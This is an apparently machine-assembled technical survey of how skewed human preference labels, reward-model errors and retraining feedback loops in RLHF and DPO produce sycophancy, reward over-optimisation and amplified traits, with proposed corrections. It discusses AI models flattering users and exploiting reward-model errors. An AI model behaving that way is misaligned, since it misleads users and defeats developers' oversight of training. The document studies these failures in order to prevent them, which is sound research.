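Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval to test how often reward models favour agreement. SycophancyEval adds a user's doubts or mistaken beliefs to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 responses, 64 under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average reward than correcting responses. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models.

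They then tested whether the sign of this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of their gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The theorem would lead us to expect this result for the model used to measure the gaps, so testing on a different model's responses was more informative.

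They also compared this second model with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This can happen even when only a minority of prompts have positive gaps, because the overall change depends on the size of the gaps as well as how many are positive. This comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because it involves a single pair of models.

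The instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their stance. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of sentiment, and they note that reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone. Some prompts also contain no real misconception. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30–40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often reward models favour agreement with a falsehood.

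### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to stop optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing the policy as little as possible. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every response that agrees with the false belief:

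penalty = β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

If every agreeing response scores 0.12 too high, the correct penalty is 0.12 at any β. When rewards vary within each group, the correct penalty depends on β. In the example with a few exceptional corrections, it is 0.79 at β = 2, 0.09 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5. A penalty tuned for one strength of optimisation can therefore be wrong for another.

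Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so one proposal uses a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement may still rise on some prompts. The penalty also doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the starting policy.

The penalty needs a program that detects agreement reliably. A response can endorse a belief indirectly, for instance by mentioning only the evidence for it, and strong optimisation will tend to favour the forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

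### Where DPO settles

DPO has the same equilibrium as RLHF if the policy can take any form. For a single pair, DPO treats β·(u − u₀) as the reward gap and fits it to the labels. The loss is lowest when this gap equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, which is g. The policy's log-odds therefore settle at u₀ + g/β, so a skew in the labels has the same effect as in RLHF.

Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if the ideal RLHF policy gives higher probability to the responses that people prefer. This condition fails if the starting policy gives a good response a very low probability. Suppose it produces that response 1% of the time, raters prefer it 73% of the time, and β is 1. RLHF raises its probability only to 2.7%. But their own formulas for the ideal policy and for DPO both give 2.7%, so this example shows a weakness of both methods, which don't guarantee that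 the policy will usually produce the response people prefer.

The methods do differ when the policy can't represent the rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest rewards the policy can represent, using a measure of closeness that gives more weight to pairs with more labels.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy starts with equal probabilities. It has a single parameter θ, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's. Suppose nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. The first is better, so DPO raises θ to fit those labels, which makes the second response less likely even though it has the highest reward.

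With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to about 1.02. If the developer collected equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, DPO would set θ to about −0.04, close to the RLHF result. The labels in this example have no skew, so the choice of pairs alone pushes the policy the wrong way. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that absorb what the policy can't represent, and it matched human preferences on new examples better than standard DPO.

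In a real DPO run reported in *BA-DPO* (2026), behaviour departed from the simple rule. In MultiPref, a collection of preference labels, the winning response tends to be longer and to use more markdown, and the two preferences are almost equally strong (log-odds of 0.99 for length and 0.98 for markdown). If each were a separate reward gap, training should amplify both. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer, but the share that used markdown rose by only 0.035, less than the uncertainty of 0.053.

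Longer answers probably contain more markdown, so part of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for markdown, or the reverse. Length may also be easier to change through training. R-DPO, a variant that penalises length, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown to 0.70, above the level under ordinary DPO. Penalising length seems to have pushed the policy towards markdown as another way to raise the reward.

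### Over-optimisation

If a policy optimises a fixed reward model for long enough, its true quality may rise and then fall while its score from that model keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic curves for this effect in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, then declined.

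A small model shows how a skew can produce this shape. Let each response have a quality Q and a length L, both of which vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The skewed reward is Q + 0.5·L. The true reward is Q − 0.5·L², so answers of unusual length in either direction are worse. If Q and L follow normal distributions, optimisation raises their averages by 1/β and 0.5/β:

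| KL coefficient β | Gain in skewed reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

Early in optimisation, better quality outweighs the harm from extra length. But the harm grows with the square of the shift in length, so it eventually exceeds the gain from better quality.

Optimising a skewed reward does not always produce a peak in true reward. If each unit of length did the same harm, true reward would either rise steadily or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found both patterns, as well as a rise then a fall and a fall then a rise.

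The 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The square root arises because the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-N has a KL divergence close to log N for large N. The limit from data has a similar origin, since M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and developers can't learn from them about anything better than the best of those. According to this law, developers should let K grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

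The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, the peak gold reward came from selecting among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak. The peak rises slowly with M, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

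More data can't make up for a skew, though. In the model with quality and length, the true gain never exceeds 2 standard deviations of quality, however many labels the developer collects. With 300,000 comparisons, the amount of data alone would limit the gain to about 5 standard deviations.

Newer kinds of reward show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested them on questions unlike those in training. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score optimised in training kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

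A reward model can also pass ordinary tests and still lead a policy to worse responses under strong optimisation. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the starting policy gives two common responses 49% of the time each and a third, worse response 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the common responses correctly, so its scores rise with quality on typical samples, but it gives the rare response the highest score. If the rare response scores 0.1 more than the best one, it becomes the more likely of these two once β drops below about 0.03.

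Very few bad labels may be enough to create such an error. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards a format, which best-of-N and DPO could then exploit. This is plausible if few other pairs differ in, say, their use of emojis. According to the paper, a policy can also usually change its formatting more easily than improve its answers.

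## When the bias depends on the model being trained

Developers often run RLHF in rounds. The current policy generates responses, raters compare them, the reward model learns from the new labels, and the policy trains against the new reward model. Each round's labels therefore depend on the policy that previous rounds produced, so the bias E[δ·X] can change as training proceeds.

New responses don't necessarily change where the reward model settles. Suppose most preferences are nearly even and raters favour length by 5 percentage points for each unit of difference, so that δ = 0.05X. If the policy's answers start to vary more in length, the bias 0.05·E[X²] and the curvature 0.25·E[X²] rise in proportion, so the displacement stays at 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The error can compound only if the skew per unit of length changes. That skew might rise because raters can't check long answers properly, or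 because they get used to them. It might also fall if raters lose patience with answers that keep getting longer.

### A bias that grows with the error

Take a single parameter with curvature 1, and let d be its displacement from the target. The bias starts at 0.1 and grows by k for each unit of displacement, so the average update is

−d + 0.1 + k·d = 0.1 − (1 − k)·d

This is zero at d = 0.1/(1 − k). The feedback cancels part of the pull towards the target, so the parameter settles farther from the target.

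At k = 1, the feedback cancels the whole pull, and the parameter drifts away at a constant rate of 0.1. When k is above 1, the equilibrium given by the formula is on the other side of the target and is unstable. At k = 1.1, the equilibrium is at −1, and a parameter that starts at the target moves away at an increasing rate.

Now suppose the developer trains to convergence in each round, using labels that reflect the previous round's model. The displacement after the next round is then 0.1 + k·d. Starting from the target, it goes as follows:

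| k | After 4 rounds | After 20 rounds | Stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 5.7 | none |

After four rounds, the last three cases look similar, although only one of them converges. Strong feedback also slows convergence. With gradual updates and step sizes of 1/n, halving the remaining distance to equilibrium requires multiplying the total number of steps by 2 at k = 0, by 4 at k = 0.5 and by about 1,000 at k = 0.9.

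The KL coefficient β can affect k. An error of d in a reward gap moves the ideal policy's log-odds by d/β. If each unit of that movement adds 0.05 to the bias in the next labels (an illustrative figure that nobody has measured), k is 0.05/β. So k is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1, and the equilibrium disappears at β = 0.05, where k reaches 1. Optimising harder in each round by lowering β could therefore make a stable loop unstable, even if the raters respond in the same way.

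### When the bias saturates

A real skew has a limit, because raters can choose a response at most 100% of the time. Suppose the bias follows 0.1 + 1.5·d but never goes above 2 or below −2. If the parameter starts at the target, it moves away as the bias grows to 2, and it settles at d = 2. This displacement is 20 times what the initial bias of 0.1 would have caused without feedback.

Another stable equilibrium is at −2, and an unstable one at −0.2 separates the two. A run that starts at −0.3 ends at −2, and one that starts at −0.1 ends at 2. Small differences in the starting model or in early labels can therefore determine which way the final model leans.

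If the developer removes the constant bias of 0.1 once the parameter has reached 2, the parameter doesn't return to the target, because the feedback alone holds it there. Dislodging it takes a push of more than 1 in the opposite direction, over ten times the bias that started the drift. At k = 0.9, removing the 0.1 does let the parameter return to the target, though slowly.

Saturation also limits the skew, but not necessarily the reward. If raters come to choose the longer answer every time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two answers in those pairs has no finite equilibrium.

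### Stable points of retraining

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy it was meant to predict. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2021). In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

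A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives back the same model. In repeated RLHF, the model is the reward model, and the data are labels on responses from a policy trained against it. The equilibrium at d = 0.1/(1 − k) is stable in this sense.

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. It uses three quantities:

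- s is the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model.
- L is the most that the gradient of the loss can change for each unit of movement in the data.
- μ is the smallest curvature of the loss for any single data point.

If two models differ by a distance D, their data differ by at most s·D, and the gradients computed on those data differ by at most s·L·D. If the curvature is at least μ, the retrained models differ by at most (s·L/μ)·D. When s·L/μ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and both converge to the same point. In the linear example, s·L is |k| and μ is 1, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1.

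Curvature matters more here than in ordinary learning. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss with no curvature for which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. The Bradley–Terry loss has very low curvature when preferences are nearly certain or few pairs differ in some direction, so the condition is most likely to fail in those cases.

Some problems have no stable point. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, but the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower. Every prediction is wrong, and with repeated retraining the predictions alternate between 0 and 1.

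### Why a stable point can be a bad one

At k = 0.9 the stable displacement is ten times the original bias, yet new labels agree with the reward model on average, so a developer who tested the model on them would find nothing to correct. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

A stable model may not even have the lowest loss among the available models. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To put numbers on a version of it, suppose that a forecast of ½ + θ makes the coin land heads with probability ½ + 0.1 + 0.3θ. The forecast matches the coin at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.3), a formula of the same form as the one for the displacement:

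| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75.0% (lowest loss) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The 75% forecast is wrong on average, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively optimal*. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close when the feedback is weak and the loss has enough curvature.

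A designer shouldn't necessarily want the optimal model either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which changes the data to make them easier to fit. A reward model could reduce its loss by steering if the policy trained with it made raters' choices more uniform, even if those choices were skewed.

### Learning while the data change

In stochastic approximation, the model changes after every measurement, and so does the distribution of the next measurement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as ordinary gradient descent with a biased gradient. Using data from the current model instead of the stable point shifts the average gradient by at most s·L times the distance between the two. This error shrinks to zero as the model approaches the stable point, so it doesn't move the limit away from that point.

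The feedback weakens the pull from μ to at least μ − s·L, which corresponds to 1 − k in the linear example. If μ − s·L is positive and the step sizes are chosen to suit it, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls like 1/n. The steps have to be larger when the remaining pull is weak, so a developer who doesn't know how strong the feedback is can't set them correctly in advance. The constant bias of 0.1 is already included in the stable point, so convergence doesn't remove it.

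People may also take time to respond to a new model. A loan applicant, for example, may need months to build a credit history that suits a bank's new rules. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) represents such delays with a Markov chain whose transitions depend on the current model. The data lag behind the distribution the current model would eventually produce, which biases the gradient. Under conditions on the loss, the sensitivity and the chain, the expected squared distance to the stable point still falls like 1/n. If raters' habits lagged behind the model in this way, the lag alone wouldn't move the equilibrium.

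The relative speed of the updates can determine whether the loop is stable. Suppose raters overreact against the model's faults, so that k = −1.5. With gradual updates, the displacement settles at 0.1/2.5 = 0.04, closer to the target than without feedback. But if the developer trains to convergence in every round, the displacement goes 0.10, −0.05, 0.18, −0.16, 0.34 and so on, with ever larger swings. For positive feedback, the stability limit is k = 1 under both training schedules.

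Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare *greedy deployment*, which releases the model after every update, with *lazy deployment*, which makes many updates on data from one model before releasing the next. Greedy deployment works well when the feedback is weak. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data, and it can converge faster when the feedback is stronger but still satisfies the stability condition.

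Repeated RLHF trains both a reward model and a policy, so their relative learning speeds are another choice. If the reward model learns much faster than the policy, it stays close to its equilibrium for the policy's current responses. This is the usual *separation of timescales* in stochastic approximation, and it lets us analyse the policy as if the reward model adjusted instantly. Common practice can be closer to the reverse, because the policy may take thousands of steps against a frozen reward model before anyone labels its new responses.

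### Stability without a limit on the feedback

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the restriction on how strongly the data respond to the model. It allows a mixture of models rather than looking for one stable model. A mixture picks a model at random from a list for each prediction, and it is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

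Their result uses *regret*, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per step goes to zero, as it does for gradient descent with suitable step sizes on a convex loss over a bounded range. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm produces is stable to within the average regret. The definitions of stability and regret are almost the same, since both compare the models actually used with the best fixed alternative on the same data. The rest of the proof shows that sampling error averages out even though each model influences the next data point.

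In the example with no stable point, an equal mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly stable. The outcomes are 1 and 0 equally often, and the mixture's average squared error is 0.260, compared with 0.250 for a constant prediction of 1/2 on the same outcomes. Full retraining, which fits only the latest data, alternates between 0 and 1 and has an error of 1. So the result covers gradient descent but not full retraining.

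Mixtures also avoid the difficulty of finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result that this problem is PPAD-hard when s·L/μ exceeds 1, so there is probably no efficient method for solving it in general.

They suggest that their theorem helps explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback, but this is true only in a limited sense. In the linear example with k = 1.1, if the developer restricts the displacement to at most 5, gradient descent starting at the target drifts to 5 and stays there. The data then average 5.6, so 5 is the best value in the allowed range and counts as stable, even though the loop has run away as far as the restriction allows. The usual regret guarantees also don't hold for reward models with many layers, because their losses are non-convex.

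### The missing term in repeated RLHF

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the feedback from the policy's side. They treat repeated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting labels on the policy's outputs. Let θ be the policy's parameters, w the reward model's weights and w*(θ) the weights that fit the data from policy θ. If J(θ, w) is the average reward minus the KL penalty, the full gradient is

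∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂w)·(dw*/dθ)

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the other part of the gradient the *parameter-steering* term. It measures how a change in the policy will affect future rewards by changing the reward model's training data.

They show that including this term is equivalent to adding a bonus or penalty to each response's reward. The amount depends on how the reward model would change if that response had slightly more weight in its training data. An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so they use an approximation. When the reward model learns to match a true utility U by squared error, the correction for a response y is proportional to

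−(r(y) − U(y))·|∇r(y)|²

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to w. If the reward model overrates a response, further training will lower its score, and the correction lowers it in advance. Underrated responses get a bonus. The method is called *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute *alignment collapse* to leaving the term out. In this failure, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and then generates data that sustain them. Their gradient formula assumes only smoothness and convexity, but their proof that training settles at a poor equilibrium covers only one idealised case, in which the reward is a weighted sum w·y, the true utility has a single peak, and the policy always chooses its best response, y = w/β.

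Because y always points in the same direction as w, each new label can only lengthen or shorten w. It can't turn it. The policy moves along a fixed line and, with negligible weight decay, stops where

U(y) = w·y

At that point the reward model is exactly right about the one response it sees and wrong about others. With the settings from the linear simulation, the policy overshoots and settles at a utility of about 5, even if w starts out pointing straight at the peak, where the utility is 10. Better labels wouldn't help, because every label in this calculation is already correct.

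The full gradient doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the policy still maximises the reward model's score. A response can earn a bonus by raising the reward model's future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved.

### What the collapse experiments test

In the linear simulation, a response has 50 dimensions, only three of which affect utility. Standard training increasingly exploited the other 47, and utility fell. FPO ended close to peak utility.

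A second simulation has ten dimensions and a small neural network as the reward model, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the network trained on the latest 50 responses, five of them new in each round. Standard training improved at first but never reached the peak, while FPO did. Gauthier and colleagues then varied the standard method to see what caused the failure:

- Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely removed it.
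- Keeping 500 responses instead of 50 didn't reliably help.
- Keeping every response from the whole run brought the policy close to the peak.

These failures all came from a reward model that was too small or had lost its earlier data. Skew could not have caused them, because the labels were the true utility throughout.

FPO can stop the policy from exploiting gaps between the reward model and the labels, but it wouldn't correct skew in the labels themselves. If raters overvalue long answers, U(y) in the correction becomes the utility that raters assign, and the correction is zero once the reward model matches their ratings. The version of FPO in both simulations also used the true utility, which real developers don't have.

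A test with language models used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt, and training reinforced the response with the highest score. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preference labels, which favored text to which it assigned a higher probability. Only the last layer of the reward model was trained, which again limited the reward model's capacity.

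Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. FPO with access to the labelling model beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The comparison was uneven, though, because only FPO could use the labelling model's judgements to choose among the eight responses.

A version that estimates the correction from recent changes in the reward model's own predictions is a fairer comparison. It won 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. Each method had a single training run, and the experiment compared only the final models. The result is some evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't show quality collapsing during training.

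### Traits that mostly don't grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeatedly training on a model's own output exaggerates its tendencies. They studied seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss". To give a model one of these traits, they trained it on a small set of examples. They then had it write new training data, trained the next model on those data, and repeated the cycle. A language model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points from the fourth cycle onwards counted as amplification.

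When each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate its predecessor's output, traits usually persisted or faded. In training on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Some traits did grow in training on chat responses, but small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the 24-example run was repeated ten times with new random seeds but the same first model, none of the repeats reproduced the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced it.

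More data made traits last longer but did not make them stronger. In the chat experiments, bliss stayed roughly constant for 20 cycles. This is close to what we should expect, because nothing in imitation pushes a model beyond the examples it copies. When traits did grow, the text often got worse, and one model with a superstitious trait ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

With DPO, by contrast, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became very short in some runs. Each cycle used the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training from the latest model.

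No raters took part, and the rule for choosing the winner always pushed the model being trained away from the original. Roe and colleagues intended this rule to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. They name sycophancy as a likely real case and cite work suggesting that users' preferences may drift towards what models already do. They also note that users might stop preferring a trait as it becomes more extreme.

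Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly eliminated the growth. One reason is that the KL penalty in the continual runs measured distance from the latest checkpoint, so the anchor moved with the policy. Even a constant skew can then accumulate. With a reward gap of 0.12 and β = 0.1, an ideal policy that starts at 50% goes to 77%, 92%, 97% and 99% over four rounds. With a fixed anchor, it reaches 77% in the first round and stays there.

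Restarting may protect less than these results suggest. For preferences constructed in this way, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the previous shift in log-odds by 1/β, even after a restart. At β = 0.1, a value Roe and colleagues used, the shift would grow tenfold each cycle. The restarted runs mostly showed no growth, so they probably stopped well short of the ideal solution. Only one restarted setup amplified a trait. It combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, which fits this explanation, although the growth stopped after the second cycle.

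### When new labels correct old errors

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of preference collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy was then trained for 6,000 steps against the new reward model, with a very weak penalty of β = 0.0001.

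Over-optimisation decreased with each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, for the methods that restarted the policy, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The new labels covered the kinds of responses that earlier policies had used to exploit the reward model, so the next reward model could score them more accurately. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

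Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling, although methods that combined reward models came closer when those models were larger.

The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy and used sampled data, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its responses had become less varied, leaving reinforcement learning few alternatives to learn from. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady average improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

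The main setups differ in ways that help explain the results:

| Setup | Source of preferences | Earlier data | Policy at the start of a round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network simulation | True utility | Latest 50 responses | Latest | Misses the peak |
| Same simulation, full history | True utility | All kept | Latest | Approaches the peak |
| Imitation of own output | None | Discarded | Original | Traits mostly persist or fade |
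| Continual DPO | Newest model always wins | Discarded | Latest | Traits grow |
| DPO with restarts | Newest model always wins | Discarded | Original | Mostly no growth |
| Iterated RLHF, pooled labels | Gold model | All kept | Original | Over-optimisation shrinks |
| Iterated RLHF, sampled labels | Gold model | Sampled | Latest | Doesn't recover |

Wolf and colleagues' encouraging result depends on labels that match the target. The same gold model labelled the responses and scored the final policies, so the evaluation would not reveal any skew in it. With skewed raters, the same procedure would probably bring the reward model closer to their skewed probability q in each round. Keeping old data and restarting the policy would still reduce other errors.

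None of these experiments measures k, because none has raters whose skew could change in response to the model. One could estimate k by having the same people compare responses from two checkpoints with different reward errors, on questions where the target probability is known. Distinguishing a skew of 0.03 from one of 0.05 by two standard errors would take about 5,000 independent labels for each checkpoint. The study would also need new raters who had never seen the model's responses, to test whether the original raters had become used to its style.

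## What it takes to correct a skew

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, so the log-odds of their choice are 1. Three explanations predict the same labels. The longer answer may deserve a reward 1 higher than the other. It may deserve only 0.4 more, with the raters' preference for length adding 0.6. Or it may deserve 0.5 less, with their preference for length adding 1.5.

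The problem is general and follows from three premises:

- However many labels we collect on a pair, they reveal only the probability q that raters choose the first response.
- The log-odds of q equal the true reward gap plus a *lean*, which is the skew measured in log-odds.
- Nothing outside the labels tells us how large the lean is.

If a response's true reward is r(y) and raters lean towards it by l(y), they choose as if its reward were r(y) + l(y). Raters with no lean would choose with the same probabilities if the true reward were r(y) + l(y), so even infinitely many labels could not distinguish the two cases. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore learn the same reward in both cases, and that reward is wrong in at least one of them.

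*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data from it would be enough to recover the true reward or an equivalent one. A model that combines a reward with an unknown skew is not identifiable in this sense.

Knowing who gave each label helps only partly. If, on the same pairs, one rater chooses the longer answer with log-odds of 1.5 and another with log-odds of 0.5, the first rater's lean toward longer answers is greater by 1, but the two leans could be 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 3 and 2. *BA-DPO* proves that, for any number of raters linked by shared comparisons, the labels determine only the differences between their leans. An unusual rater can therefore be detected from the labels, but a lean that all raters share can't.

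Limited attention adds another unknown. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice as

log-odds = default lean + attention × true reward gap

For any proposed rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default leans reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. A choice probability close to 50% may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that raters missed a large difference. With attention of 0.1, a true reward gap of 2 produces a 55% preference.

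Labels can sometimes show that something is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing found that human votes from Chatbot Arena departed from this rule by more than sampling noise could explain. But the test can't detect a consistent preference for longer answers, because length adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, and these amounts cancel when the three log-odds are added.

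Some methods called "robust" address problems other than skew. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a second preference model to reduce the variance of the reward estimate. Its theorem splits the policy's shortfall into a part due to variance and a part due to the wrong choice of model, and the method reduces only the first. A skew that all raters share appears in neither part, because the theorem treats the raters' own preferences as the truth.

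To correct a skew, then, a designer needs information from outside the labels.

### A known flip rate

If raters click the wrong button on a known fraction ε of labels, at random, we can undo the damage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the correction into the loss for each label:

[(1 − ε)·(loss on the recorded label) − ε·(loss on the reversed label)]/(1 − 2ε)

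For a single pair, this has the same effect as replacing each label y with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If ε is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. When p is 0.80, raters choose the first response with probability 0.74, but the corrected labels average 0.80, so the equilibrium returns to the target.

The correction also amplifies noise. The bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This factor is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. Matching the precision of clean labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

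Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it. This restrains extreme rewards but doesn't correct flips. In the example, it moves the average label from the raters' 0.74 to 0.69, which is farther from 0.80.

The unbiased loss introduces its own errors when its assumption about flipped labels is wrong. If nobody flips any labels but the developer assumes a rate of 10%, a true preference of 0.80 becomes 0.875. A true preference of 0.95 becomes 1.06, which no finite reward gap can match. The correction also makes a directional skew worse. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the same correction raises that figure to 56.25%.

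Developers rarely know the flip rate, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, treat it as a setting to tune. Their loss for a reward model is

−log[(e^g + a)/(e^g + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η)

where g is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and η is the assumed flip rate. If the assumed rate is right, this loss has the same equilibrium as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss. The main difference is that a label has almost no influence when it strongly contradicts the model.

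Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that the better response has a target probability of 1. If that probability is really 0.80 and no labels are flipped, an assumed rate of 0.2 raises it to 1. In the bakery example, where 70% of raters preferred the praise, an assumed rate of 0.3 or more would train the model to give praise a 100% probability of being better.

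In their tests, each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that response with the starting model's default output. For summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, the chosen responses won 79.4% of comparisons with the ordinary loss and 82.8% with the new loss. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random, the figures were 69.1% and 77.5%. Random flips are exactly the kind of error that the new loss assumes. The gain without added flips is more interesting because real labels contain other errors too, but GPT-5 may share some of the raters' biases.

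### A bound on the skew

A designer may not know the skew but may be confident that it never exceeds some amount ρ. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, minimise the worst loss that any skew within this bound could cause. This worst-case loss has a simple formula.

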